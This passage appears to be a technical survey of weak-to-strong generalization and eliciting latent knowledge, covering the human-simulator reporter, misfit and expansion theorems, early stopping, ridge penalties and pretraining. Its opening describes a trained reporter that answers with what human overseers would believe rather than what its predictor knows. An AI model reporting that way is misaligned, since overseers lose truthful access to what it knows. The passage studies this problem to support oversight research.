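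The human simulator is a copy of the supervisor. If people make systematic mistakes in the training answers, the simulator fits those answers better than the direct translator does, as in the copying argument. If they make none, both reporters have the same loss, and inductive bias determines how the trained reporter answers in situations people can't judge. Christiano and colleagues concentrate on the error-free case because they think the bias is the more fundamental obstacle. In an appendix, they add that a bias strong enough to select the direct translator with perfect data would still select it despite some errors. For instance, if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be acceptable. Similarly, in the worked example, a fixed penalty prevents the student from copying the supervisor as long as the labels contain few enough errors.

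One way to discourage the human simulator is to add a penalty to the training objective that falls more heavily on it than on the direct translator. A penalty on complexity does this only while the translator is the simpler of the two, which may stop being true as the predictor becomes more complex. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, but the size of that model is fixed, while the translator's mapping between human concepts and the predictor's representations can grow without any obvious limit. If the predictor represents the room as atoms or fields, translating its state into "the diamond is on the pedestal" may take a more complicated function than simulating a person.

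Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. People in this world see only how many cells are on in each large block, and think in terms of objects that move, collide and decay. Each object is a pattern of cells. The direct translator must store every pattern, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells in the patterns. The human simulator needs only rules of thumb for how the objects behave, so its size grows more slowly. With large enough patterns, the human simulator is the simpler reporter.

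A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness. The human simulator must reason through a person's whole picture of the situation to answer even one question, but this takes a roughly fixed amount of computation if the training questions are easy for people. The direct translator could also be slow, because it has to look up answers in a predictor that may have 10¹³ variables. This counterexample is weaker than the one against simplicity, because the direct translator can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done, and a data set with hard enough questions might make the human simulator slower. Christiano and colleagues leave that possibility open for further research.

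"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing reporters that rely on the late stages of the predictor's computation. The predictor must compute where the diamond is before it can compute what the camera shows, so an honest reporter could stop early. The counterexample is a careful thief who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond, then steals it only if nobody will notice. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can compute what people will believe before it can compute whether the theft will happen. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either fact finishes sooner than the honest one and answers that the diamond is safe.

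The Alignment Research Center, which did this work, later held a contest for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* cover 197 proposals and give counterexamples to each main family. One proposal was to penalize a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only slightly. The counterexample was a predictor that might store its picture of the world as sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely changes the state but greatly changes the world it describes. Some counterexamples needed extra pessimistic assumptions, and the center awarded prizes to proposals that survived all the counterexamples it had already listed.

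None of this proves that every penalty must fail. The argument about two groups of developers with identical labels doesn't rule out the penalties, because they depend on the student's internal workings as well as its inputs and labels. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

### From possible learners to actual ones

These arguments all show that some bad learner or bad task exists, but not how often either comes up in ordinary training. Christiano and colleagues write that it isn't obvious whether gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters, would find the human simulator or the direct translator. The possibility that it would find the human simulator is enough for them to reject the training method.

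The experimental results for actual learners are mixed. Burns and colleagues' linear students hardly improved on supervisors they could represent exactly, while the language models fell well short of copying their supervisors completely, even though plain fine-tuning does nothing to discourage copying.

A guarantee for such students therefore has to cover a narrower class of learners, with a justification for excluding the others. Theorems about weak-to-strong generalization narrow the class by assumption, typically that the student can't fit its supervisor's errors without making additional errors elsewhere.

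## What must a student be unable to fit in order to correct its supervisor?

Two theorems from 2024 rule out the student copying its supervisor by assuming limits on what the student can fit. One is geometric and shows that the student improves on its supervisor when the supervisor's function lies outside the set of functions the student can learn. The other relies on the student giving the same answer to pairs of similar examples, where the supervisor has labeled one correctly and the other incorrectly.

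### The misfit inequality

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) analyzes a student whose internal representation stays fixed during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes only what is calculated from the numbers in that representation, usually a weighted sum. F is the set of functions that the student can learn this way. As before, f is the correct function and g is the supervisor's. The trained student is s.

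The outputs are real numbers, such as a score between 0 and 1, and the error is the mean squared difference. Write ‖a − b‖² for the average of (a(x) − b(x))² over all inputs. The misfit is then ‖s − g‖², not the share of answers on which student and supervisor disagree. The theorem has three assumptions:

- F is convex, which means that any weighted average of two functions in F is also in F.
- The correct function f is in F (realizability).
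- Training finds the function in F that is closest to g over the whole distribution of inputs.

Under these assumptions,

student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. The theorem assumes nothing about what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes.

The proof considers the functions on a straight path from s to f, which have the form s + t(f − s) for t between 0 and 1. Each is a weighted average of s and f, so convexity and realizability together put the whole path inside F. Since s is the function in F closest to g, no step along the path can bring the student closer to g:

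‖s + t(f − s) − g‖² ≥ ‖s − g‖²

The left side equals ‖s − g‖² + 2t · E[(f − s)(s − g)] + t²‖f − s‖², where E is the average over inputs. The last two terms must therefore add up to at least zero. Dividing them by t and letting t shrink to zero leaves E[(f − s)(s − g)] ≥ 0. The supervisor's error has a similar expansion:

‖f − g‖² = ‖f − s‖² + ‖s − g‖² + 2E[(f − s)(s − g)]

The last term isn't negative, so the supervisor's error is at least the student's error plus the misfit. This is Pythagoras' theorem for a triangle whose angle at s is 90 degrees or more.

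A small example shows which errors disappear. Suppose the task is to score how positive a film review is, and the only two inputs are a review and a close paraphrase of it, both with a correct score of 0.5. The student's representation is identical for the two texts, so it has to give them the same score. Here is what it learns from two different supervisors:

| Supervisor's scores | Student's scores | Supervisor's error | Misfit | Student's error |
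|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The supervisors are equally accurate. The one in the top row errs mainly by scoring the two texts differently, which the student can't reproduce. The one in the bottom row errs mainly by scoring both too high, and the student copies that.

If F contains g, the function in F closest to g is g itself, so the student copies its supervisor exactly. The misfit is then zero, and the inequality guarantees only that the student is no worse than its supervisor. The guaranteed gain comes entirely from the distance between g and F.

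Without convexity and realizability, the misfit only loosely bounds the student's error. By the triangle inequality, a student with a misfit of 0.04 and a supervisor with an error of 0.10 could have any error from (√0.10 − √0.04)² ≈ 0.014 to (√0.10 + √0.04)² ≈ 0.27. The two assumptions reduce the upper limit to 0.06. The lower limit applies to every student, so a close copy can't be much better than its supervisor. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar limit for classification, where the student's improvement is at most a constant times the square root of its disagreement with the supervisor. Training on weak labels reduces this disagreement, so fitting them more closely lowers the limit on the student's improvement.

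### When realizability fails

If the correct scores are instead 0.5 for the review and 0.3 for the paraphrase, the student must still give both the same score. Its best choice is 0.4, with an error of 0.01. A supervisor that scores the texts 0.9 and 0.5 has an error of 0.10. The student learns 0.7 for both, so the misfit is 0.04. For this supervisor error and misfit, the inequality gave a student error of at most 0.06, but the student's actual error is 0.10, the same as its supervisor's. The small real difference that the representation misses is enough to cancel the gain.

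Charikar and colleagues cover such cases in a second theorem, which adds error terms to the inequality. One grows with the square root of ε, the lowest error that any function in F can reach. The others arise because the student trains on n examples instead of the whole distribution. They shrink in inverse proportion to the fourth root of n, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels. The theorem holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of examples.

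The extra terms can be large. The researchers tested the inequality on datasets of molecular properties, with a pretrained chemistry model as the student and much smaller models as supervisors. On ESOL, a set of solubility measurements, subtracting the misfit from one supervisor's error gave −0.89, but a squared error can't be negative, and the student's actual error was 1.39.

Misfit can also measure how much accuracy the student loses. In a test on artificial data, Charikar and colleagues reversed the usual roles and had an eight-layer network supervise a two-layer one. The supervisor's labels were almost correct, and the student's misfit matched its loss in accuracy. Misfit also matched the loss when the eight-layer network was the student and both networks had little pretraining data. The larger network could represent more functions, but it had learned a worse representation. In this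 theory, a "strong" student is therefore one whose representation suits the task, regardless of its size.

### When convexity fails

Convexity holds when fine-tuning adjusts only a final linear layer, because the average of two weighted sums is another weighted sum. It generally fails when fine-tuning changes the whole network, because usually no single network of the same size can compute the average of two networks' predictions.

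Without convexity, the student can do worse than its supervisor even if F contains the correct function. Suppose the correct output for a single input is 0, and the supervisor outputs 0.4. If F contains only two functions, one that outputs 0 and one that outputs 0.7, the student learns the second because 0.7 is closer to 0.4. The supervisor's squared error is 0.16 and the student's is 0.49. The proof fails here because the path from s to f leaves F.

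Real failures of convexity may be less damaging. When Charikar and colleagues made F non-convex by putting a nonlinear function after the final layer, the gain on artificial tasks still matched the misfit for all three common functions they tried.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the inequality to Bregman divergences, a family of losses that includes squared error and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence differs from the cross-entropy only by a term that doesn't depend on the prediction. A version of Pythagoras' theorem holds for the whole family, so the same proof idea works.

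Applying the inequality to classification takes two changes to the usual training. First, the student has to minimize the KL divergence with its own probabilities in the place where ordinary training puts the supervisor's, which matters because the divergence isn't symmetric. Second, the student needs a different final layer. A standard one turns a weighted sum into a probability, and the average of two such layers is usually not another layer of the same kind, so the set of possible layers isn't convex. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore let the student average the outputs of k final layers. The inequality then holds up to an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. It still requires realizability, and it concerns the cross-entropy, so it doesn't guarantee higher accuracy.

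They tested this method on four language datasets with k = 100, using the smallest GPT-2 model to supervise larger ones. Every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor, but the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit, contrary to the inequality. They attribute much of the discrepancy to a failure of realizability, since the strong models had a substantial loss even when trained on correct labels. Gain and misfit matched more closely when the researchers scored everything against the best strong model's predictions instead of the correct labels, which makes realizability true by construction. The closer match supports their explanation, but a student can do well on this measure by reproducing the strong model's errors.

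*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) drops the convexity and realizability assumptions. Its inequality compares errors averaged over the training randomness of both models and adds an explicit residual term to the right-hand side. For squared error, the residual is zero if the student's prediction equals the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have led to that student.

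This condition replaces one restriction with another. When it holds, the student's gain is the remaining variation among those possible supervisors, so the student gains nothing on an input where they would all make the same mistake. For example, averaging would not remove a background rule that all supervisors learn from the same kind of data.

Xu and colleagues show that the residual vanishes in one example, where a very wide student is trained on n labels from a linear supervisor with d weights, and n is less than d. The misfit, and therefore the gain, approaches B(1 − n/d), where B is the variance of the supervisor's weights. The gain is B/2 with half as many labels as weights, and it disappears as n approaches d because d labels would determine the supervisor completely. But nearly all of the supervisor's output in this example is random variation, so a student that ignored its labels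 and always output zero would gain B, more than the trained student does.

### The word-counting student

Similarities between examples place a different kind of limit on copying. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) introduces this limit with a supervisor that labels film reviews positive if they contain "incredible" and negative if they contain "horrible", and leaves the rest unlabeled.

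Suppose the student is a bag-of-words classifier, which gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. It can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. It then reproduces all of the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones, and can only guess on reviews that contain neither word. In the misfit inequality, F contains g and the misfit is zero. A penalty on large weights might lead the student to a different solution, but the student can still represent an exact copy of the supervisor.

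The student can be a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on another model's representation, in this case that of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. The supervisor, a word rule, labels "It is incredible that anyone paid to see this" positive and "It is horrible that anyone paid to see this" negative. Both sentences are complaints, and a probe that gives them the same label must contradict the supervisor on one. In a test by Lang and colleagues, such a probe made fewer errors than the word rule on negative reviews, but not on positive ones.

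Both students learn from the same supervisor labels, so a theorem that doesn't take the student into account can't explain the difference. Lang and colleagues show that an earlier bound of this kind limits the student's error on labeled reviews to 4α(1 − α), where α is the supervisor's error rate. When α = 0.1, the bound is 0.36, more than three times the supervisor's error.

### Neighborhoods, robustness and expansion

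Their theorem uses three definitions:

- The **neighborhood** of an input is the set of inputs that count as similar to it, such as the paraphrases of a text. The relation is symmetric, so if one text is a neighbor of another, the reverse also holds.
- A student is **robust** at an input if it gives that input and all its neighbors the same label.
- **Expansion** connects the correctly labeled and mislabeled examples of one class. The data have (c, q)-expansion if every group that makes up a share p of the correctly labeled examples, with p greater than q, has neighbors among more than a share c · p of the mislabeled ones.

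The theorem requires expansion only for sets of correctly labeled examples on which some function available to the student is both right and robust.

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 negative reviews, 900 correctly and 100 as positive, and a robust student is right on all 900. Expansion with c = 0.8 and q = 0.1 means that more than 80 of the mislabeled reviews are neighbors of those 900. Because the student gives neighbors the same label, it is also right on these, and so corrects most of its supervisor's errors.

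If a robust student copied all 100 errors, it could not be right on any review with a mislabeled neighbor. Any group of more than 90 correctly labeled reviews includes at least one such review, so the student could be right on at most 90 of the 900 correctly labeled reviews and would contradict at least 810 of its training labels. A student that is right on all 1,000 reviews contradicts only 100.

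The theorem turns this into a bound on the student's error within one class:

student error ≤ [2α / (1 − 2α)] · ρ + d + α(1 − 3c/2)

Here α is the supervisor's error rate in that class, which must be below one half, d is the share of examples on which the student disagrees with the weak labels, and ρ is the share on which the student isn't robust. The bound also requires that q is less than ¾(1 − 2α), and that the student disagrees with the weak label or isn't robust on at most a share (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of the examples.

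The last two terms are easiest to understand for a student that is robust everywhere (ρ = 0) and has only two possible labels. Let u be the share of mislabeled examples that the student gets right. These make up αu of all examples, and on each of them it disagrees with the supervisor. The rest of its disagreements, d − αu, are correctly labeled examples that it gets wrong. Adding the mislabeled examples that it also gets wrong gives

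student error = (d − αu) + α(1 − u) = d + α − 2αu

Because disagreement is limited, the student is right on at least three quarters of the correctly labeled examples. By expansion, u is then at least ¾c, and substituting ¾c for u gives d + α(1 − 3c/2).

If the supervisor's error α is 0.10, c is 0.8 and the student disagrees with a share d = 0.09 of the weak labels, the bound on the student's error is 0.09 + 0.1 × (1 − 1.2) = 0.07. A robust student that meets the conditions must disagree with more than a share cα of the labels, here 0.08. The bound is lower than the supervisor's error only if d is below 1.5cα, here 0.12. So the theorem guarantees an improvement only for students that fit the weak labels about as well as robustness allows.

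In the expansion theorem, more disagreement therefore reduces the guaranteed gain, whereas more misfit increased it in the earlier inequality. There, training had found the function in F closest to the supervisor, so the remaining misfit measured what the student could not copy. In the expansion theorem, c measures how much of the supervisor's error the student must correct, and further disagreement may consist of new mistakes.

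The first term measures how much the student's failures of robustness add to the bound. If the student isn't robust at 5% of the examples, the term adds 0.0125 when the supervisor's error rate is 10%, and 0.2 when it is 40%.

Full robustness is strict because a single neighbor with a different label violates it. Lang and colleagues also prove a version that lets the student give a different label to a small share η of an example's neighbors. If a random neighbor gets a different label only 1% of the time on average, at most 10% of examples can exceed a limit of η = 0.1. This version requires the data to satisfy a stronger form of expansion, which must still hold when a small share of the links between neighbors is ignored.

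Expansion also doesn't ensure that the student corrects every error. With c = 0.8, about a fifth of the mislabeled examples may have no correctly labeled neighbors, and a robust student can copy all of those errors. In the earlier example, the 20 backdoored programs that the supervisor labels "secure" could be the ones without such neighbors. The theorem could still guarantee a lower error rate for insecure programs as a whole.

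The same reasoning covers examples that the supervisor doesn't label, such as reviews with neither "incredible" nor "horrible". Lang and colleagues call good performance on these examples coverage expansion. A robust student that was wrong on many unlabeled reviews would also be wrong on their labeled neighbors, where it would disagree with the supervisor's correct labels. Their bound assumes that unlabeled examples have enough neighbors among both the correctly labeled and the mislabeled ones. For a fully robust student, the error on unlabeled examples is then at most the larger of q and (d − cα) / [c(1 − 2α)]. With the same values of α, c and d, the fraction is about 0.016, so at q = 0.1 the bound is 0.10. That is weak for a classifier but much better than guessing.

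### Which assumption is the favorable bias?

Both theorems include some assumptions that affect whether the student learns the correct labels or copies its supervisor, and others that have little to do with this. The table separates the two kinds.

| Theorem | Assumption | Is it the favorable inductive bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit inequality | Training finds the function in F closest to g | No, a perfect copyist also does this |
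| Misfit inequality | F is convex | No, a convex set can contain g |
| Misfit inequality | F contains f | **Yes, in part** |
| Misfit inequality | F does not contain g (needed for any gain) | **Yes, the other part** |
| Expansion theorem | The supervisor errs on less than half of each class | No, this concerns the supervisor |
| Expansion theorem | Correctly labeled examples have enough mislabeled neighbors | Mostly no, this concerns the data, although the student's functions determine which groups must expand |
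| Expansion theorem | The student fits the weak labels well enough | No, copying fits them better |
| Expansion theorem | The student gives neighbors the same label | **Yes** |

Giving neighbors the same label helps only if the neighborhoods suit the task. If a student treats the cow and camel photographs with similar backgrounds as neighbors, it still labels neighbors consistently, but cows on grass are not neighbors of the cows on sand that the supervisor mislabels. Expansion then fails, and the theorem gives no guarantee. The theorem could apply if the neighborhoods were based on the animal's shape. A developer who chooses the neighborhoods is therefore making an assumption about which differences between inputs matter.

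### Students that can fit more functions

Both favorable assumptions become harder to satisfy as the student gains functions. In the misfit inequality, adding functions to F can't increase the distance from g to the nearest of them, so the misfit stays the same or falls. In the first review example, a student able to tell the review from its paraphrase could score them 0.9 and 0.3, as its supervisor did. The misfit would fall from 0.09 to 0, and the student's error would rise from 0.01 to 0.10. A larger set is more likely to contain the correct function, but also the supervisor's. If F contained every function, the guaranteed gain would always be zero.

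In the expansion theorem, each additional function the student can represent can add a group of examples that must have enough mislabeled neighbors. The constant c has to hold for the worst group, so adding functions can only lower c or leave it unchanged. Robustness also becomes less likely, because a more flexible student has more ways to separate neighbors. In the example with 1,000 reviews, a robust student that classifies every correctly labeled review correctly contradicts more than 80 of its labels. A student that can treat a mislabeled review differently from its paraphrases can match every label, and the training objective rewards that.

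A student's parameter count alone doesn't determine whether it can copy its supervisor. The arguments above compare a set of functions with a larger set that contains it, but a bigger pretrained model also has a different representation, so its functions need not include those of a smaller one. In Mulgund and Pabbaraju's experiments, the misfit rose and the test loss fell as the student grew from GPT-2 Medium to GPT-2 XL with the same supervisor. They trained only the student's final layers, so a better representation could have made the supervisor's errors harder for those layers to fit. In the linear example of Xu and colleagues, by contrast, a wider student has a lower misfit.

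Fine-tuning a whole large network lets it fit far more functions than training only its final layer. If such a student can represent g, the misfit inequality does not guarantee any gain. The expansion theorem may still apply, but only if training selects a robust function over a copy of g that fits the labels better.

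## How do regularization, early stopping and pretraining keep a capable student from copying errors?

A student that can represent its supervisor's errors doesn't necessarily learn them. Training reaches some functions before others. It can also end at a function that fits the labels less closely than the student could, or at the one with the smallest weights among several that fit equally well. Theorists have studied how these tendencies can favor the correct function in models simple enough to analyze exactly. Most of their results hold in the limit of very large models and datasets, or with high probability over random features and data.

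### Early stopping

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student can outperform its supervisor without pretraining. Both models are random feature networks, which have two layers. The first layer's weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the second layer's weights, which determine how the neurons' outputs are added up. The student has many more neurons than the supervisor. The supervisor learns from correct labels on unlimited data, so its errors come only from having too few neurons. The student's second-layer weights start at zero, and it learns from the supervisor's outputs, also on unlimited data.

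Any function of the inputs is a sum of patterns, ranging from broad to intricate. Random neurons respond strongly to broad patterns and weakly to intricate ones, and gradient descent learns each pattern at a rate ψ that depends on how strongly they respond to it. After training for time t, a very wide student has learned a share 1 − e^(−ψt) of each pattern in its supervisor's output.

A supervisor with few neurons can't produce a broad pattern without adding errors. Each neuron also responds to many intricate patterns, and these responses don't average out as well as they would across many neurons. The supervisor's errors therefore consist largely of intricate patterns, which the student learns slowly.

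The size of the residue follows from the supervisor's error by simple geometry. Let f be the correct function, scaled so that its mean square is 1, and let E be the supervisor's mean squared error. The supervisor's output is the closest function to f that its neurons can produce, so it equals (1 − E) · f plus a residue with a mean square of E(1 − E). If E = 0.10, the output is 0.9 · f plus a residue with a mean square of 0.09. The missing tenth of f contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the error, and the residue contributes the other 0.09.

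Suppose that f is a single broad pattern with ψ = 1 and that every pattern in the residue has ψ = 0.01. The student's error then changes as follows:

| Training time | Share of the signal learned | Share of the residue learned | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.186 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 7% | 0.011 |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0.100 |

The best time to stop is around t = 7, when the student has learned nearly all of the signal and little of the residue. With further training, it learns the residue too and eventually matches its supervisor exactly.

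Even perfectly timed early stopping can't bring this student's error below 0.01. A student trained from zero learns only some share of each pattern in the supervisor's output, so it can't restore the tenth of f that the supervisor is missing, which leaves an error of E². For correct functions made of many patterns, Medvedev and colleagues prove a slightly lower limit, ¾E². The limit doesn't apply to fine-tuning a pretrained student, which may start with a part of f that the supervisor lacks. The limit still allows a high PGR. If the ceiling model has no error, reducing the error from 0.10 to 0.01 recovers 90% of the gap.

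*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) works out when a student's error can shrink to the order of the square of its supervisor's error. It ranks patterns by degree, where degree 1 is a steady rise along one input direction and higher degrees have more bends. For inputs of d numbers, the student learns a pattern of degree k at a rate of about 1/d^(k+1), so each additional degree takes about d times as long. Suppose the correct function has a single degree k and the supervisor has clearly more than d^k neurons. Stopping training at the right time then makes the student's error proportional to the square of the supervisor's. With d = 100, k = 1 and 10,000 neurons, the supervisor's error is around 1/100 and the student's around 1/10,000, ignoring constant factors. The result assumes that the network's random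 features behave like Gaussian ones, which simulations support but nobody has proved for this two-stage training.

The right time to stop depends on the degree of the correct function. If that function mixes several degrees, they may need different stopping times, and the gain can be less than quadratic. If the function is too intricate for the supervisor to learn, no stopping time improves the error by more than a constant factor. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds a similar benefit in linear regression, where a student that takes fewer training steps than its supervisor filters out noise in the supervisor's weakest directions. The tests of the random feature theory used simulated random feature networks, not language models.

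### A penalty on large weights

Regularization is any restriction that keeps a model from fitting its training data as closely as it could, and early stopping is one form of it. Ridge regression regularizes explicitly by fitting a linear function to minimize the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, so a larger λ produces smaller weights. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) uses ridge regression for both models. The supervisor learns from correct labels with random noise added, and the student learns from the supervisor's outputs on new inputs. Both models have d weights, so a student with no penalty and enough inputs copies its supervisor exactly.

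The best penalty for the supervisor is λ* = σ²d/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise, d is the number of weights and n is the number of examples the supervisor trains on. With σ² = 1, 500 weights and 2,000 examples, as in one simulation, λ* is 0.25. If the supervisor's penalty is λ* or higher, no student trained with ordinary ridge regression can outperform it. If the supervisor's penalty is lower, the student can add the regularization that the supervisor lacked.

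Suppose, for example, that the inputs have two uncorrelated directions, each with variance 1, and the correct weights are 1 and 0. A supervisor trained without a penalty has weights 1 and 0.5 because it fit noise in the second direction. Its error is 0² + 0.5² = 0.25. Given plenty of labels, the student learns the supervisor's weight in each direction divided by one plus the penalty on that direction.

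| Supervisor's weights | Student's penalties | Student's weights | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.64 and 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 and 3 | 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 3 and 0 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

In the first row, shrinking both weights adds 0.04 to the error in the first direction and removes 0.09 in the second. Any penalty between 0 and 2/3 gives this student some gain, and 0.25 gives the largest. In the second row, the supervisor has already shrunk its weights by the best amount, so shrinking them again increases the error.

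The range of useful penalties depends on how many labels the student has. When it has more labels than weights, every penalty between zero and some upper limit works, as in the example. When it has fewer, the penalty must also exceed a lower limit, and for some combinations of noise and data no penalty works. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) reports a larger benefit for wide random feature students. With a suitable penalty, they can have a better scaling law than their supervisor, meaning that their error falls faster as models and data grow.

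The student in the third row of the table uses weighted ridge regression, which penalizes some directions more than others. It outperforms a supervisor that already had the best uniform penalty, because it shrinks the irrelevant weight while keeping the relevant one. In the fourth row, the penalties are swapped, and the student's error is four times its supervisor's.

Moniri and Hassani show that a weighted penalty has the same effect as a uniform one on the last layer of a linear network whose first layer stretches some directions. Pretraining can therefore determine how strongly an ordinary penalty acts in each direction. In their model, pretraining makes the penalty very weak along one direction. Compared with uniform ridge regression, this reduces the student's error by an amount proportional to ζ², where ζ is the correlation between that direction and the correct one. In simulations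 where the supervisor had its best penalty, students with a low ζ never outperformed the supervisor, while students with a high ζ did for some penalties.

A wrong guess does no harm in this model because it lets in noise from only one of a great many directions. The last row of the table shows that a wrong guess isn't always harmless, since penalizing the correct direction can do much more damage than failing to single it out. All of these tests used simulated Gaussian data, and none used a language model.

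### Fitting every weak label exactly

A student can also do well without a regularization penalty or early stopping. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) analyzes linear classifiers that fit every weak label, including the wrong ones, and still classify new inputs correctly. When a classifier has more features than training examples, many sets of weights fit all the labels. Gradient descent from zero tends toward the one with the smallest sum of squares, and this preference is the student's inductive bias.

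Their theorem describes the student's features with a few exponents, all relative to n, the number of correctly labeled examples used to train the supervisor. Some directions in the features are favored, meaning they vary more than the rest. The correct label is the sign of the input's value along one of these directions. The last column gives an example with n = 1,000.

| Quantity | Size | Example |
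|---|---|---|
| Weak labels | n^u | to be determined |
| Student's features | n^p | 1,000,000 (p = 2) |
| Favored directions | n^r | about 32 (r = 0.5) |
| Share of total variance in all favored directions | n^(−q) | 0.4% (q = 0.8) |

Each favored direction holds a share n^(−(q+r)) of the total variance, so the correct direction's share shrinks as q + r grows. In the example, its share is about 1 part in 8,000, compared with about 1 in a million for an ordinary direction. The supervisor uses a subset of the student's features, so the student can represent it exactly. The supervisor has its own exponents, p_w, q_w and r_w. With q_w + r_w = 1.5, the correct direction holds only about 1 part in 32,000 of the variance in the supervisor's features.

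As n grows, the student's error tends to zero if

u > q_w + r_w − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r))

and to one half, which is guessing, if u is below this threshold. Fewer labels suffice when the correct direction is prominent, whether in the supervisor's features or in the student's. In the example, the minimum is the smaller of 0.5 and 0.4, so the threshold is 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1. This corresponds to about 2,000 weak labels, ignoring constant factors.

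The supervisor's error tends to one half when p_w + 1 is less than 2(q_w + r_w), which holds here if p_w = 1.8. A supervisor that is close to guessing can therefore train a nearly perfect student, but only if the student has better features. If both models have the same features, the conditions for the supervisor to fail and the student to succeed contradict each other, so a model that is only guessing can't improve by training on its own labels.

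To see where the threshold comes from, write the student's score for a new input as a times the input's value along the correct direction, plus b times unrelated noise. Its accuracy is then

1/2 + arctan(a/b)/π

The supervisor's classifier has a small component in the correct direction and many components elsewhere. Fitting labels through a faint direction takes large weights, so the student with the smallest weights relies more on the favored directions. Above the threshold, the ratio a/b grows without limit as n grows, and below it the ratio shrinks to zero. A ratio of 0.1 gives 53% accuracy, a ratio of 1 gives 75% and a ratio of 10 gives 97%.

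The theorem also requires u to be less than both q + r and (p + 1 + q + r − q_w − r_w)/2, which are 1.3 and 1.4 in the example, so it covers only up to about 8,000 weak labels. Wu and Sahai expect imitation once the labels far outnumber the student's features, here well over a million, because that many labels are enough to determine the supervisor's classifier. They expect it with fewer labels if the supervisor relies mostly on a wrong direction that the student's features moderately favor. The background of the cow and camel photographs might be such a direction for a student whose pretraining made backgrounds prominent.

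In simulations with n = 50, the student's accuracy rose gradually with the number of labels. The sharp threshold appears only as n grows, and it depends on the correct direction aligning exactly with a favored one. Wu and Sahai argue that without exact alignment, the error should move between two intermediate levels. They did not test the theorem on language models.

### What pretraining supplies

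So far, the student's features have been fixed, and training has changed only how the student combines them. Fine-tuning the whole network also changes the features, so it can improve them or destroy useful ones. Theories of this process differ mainly in what they assume the student has already learned.

Moniri and Hassani make the strongest assumption, which is that pretraining has already taught the student the hard part of the task. In their nonlinear model, the correct output depends on an easy direction and a hard one. They compare these to the vocabulary (easy to learn but specific to the language) and reasoning (hard to learn but useful everywhere) needed to hold a conversation in an unfamiliar language. The supervisor learns only the easy direction, and a single gradient step on its labels teaches that direction to the student without erasing the hard one. The result covers only that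 step, and they warn that too much training on the supervisor's labels could make the student forget the hard direction.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume that the student starts near the correct answer. The correct output depends only on the input's position along one direction, and the curve relating the two has no linear or quadratic trend. The weak supervisor uses the same curve but a somewhat wrong direction. In their setup, pretraining finds the direction along which unlabeled data vary most. The student starts from that direction and adjusts it using one new label from the supervisor at each step.

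A random start doesn't work. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the correct one, and the student makes almost no progress from there even with correct labels, if the number of labels is proportional to the number of dimensions. From a start that is close enough, training pulls the student toward the correct direction. At a distance D, the pull is at least

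μD² − φD

where μ measures the strength of the pull and φ limits how far the weak labels can distort it. The pull is positive while D is greater than φ/μ. The theorem bounds the student's expected squared distance, after long training, by 2φ²/μ² plus a term for the randomness of individual steps. "Close enough" means an angle of between 0.6° and 6.1° for the three example curves they calculated, though in simulations it extended to about 50°.

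This bound doesn't always imply that the student beats its supervisor. The supervisor's direction fits the weak labels perfectly, so training doesn't move a student that is already there. If that direction also lies in the favorable region, the same inequality limits its distance to φ/μ and its squared distance to φ²/μ², which is at most half the student's bound. The theorem therefore guarantees a gain only when the supervisor is outside the region and the student starts inside it. In the simulations, students with a good start quickly overtook their supervisor, but with very long training their error slowly rose back toward the supervisor's.

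Of these theories, only the one by Yao and colleagues was tested on language models. They used 154 checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from that of OLMo-7B, two open language models. For each checkpoint, they trained a linear final layer on weak labels from a model with about 1 billion parameters. The task was reward modeling, with one dataset on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. Students from the earliest checkpoints (about the first 15 for Pythia) failed to beat their supervisor. Performance improved at later checkpoints, then leveled off and fluctuated.

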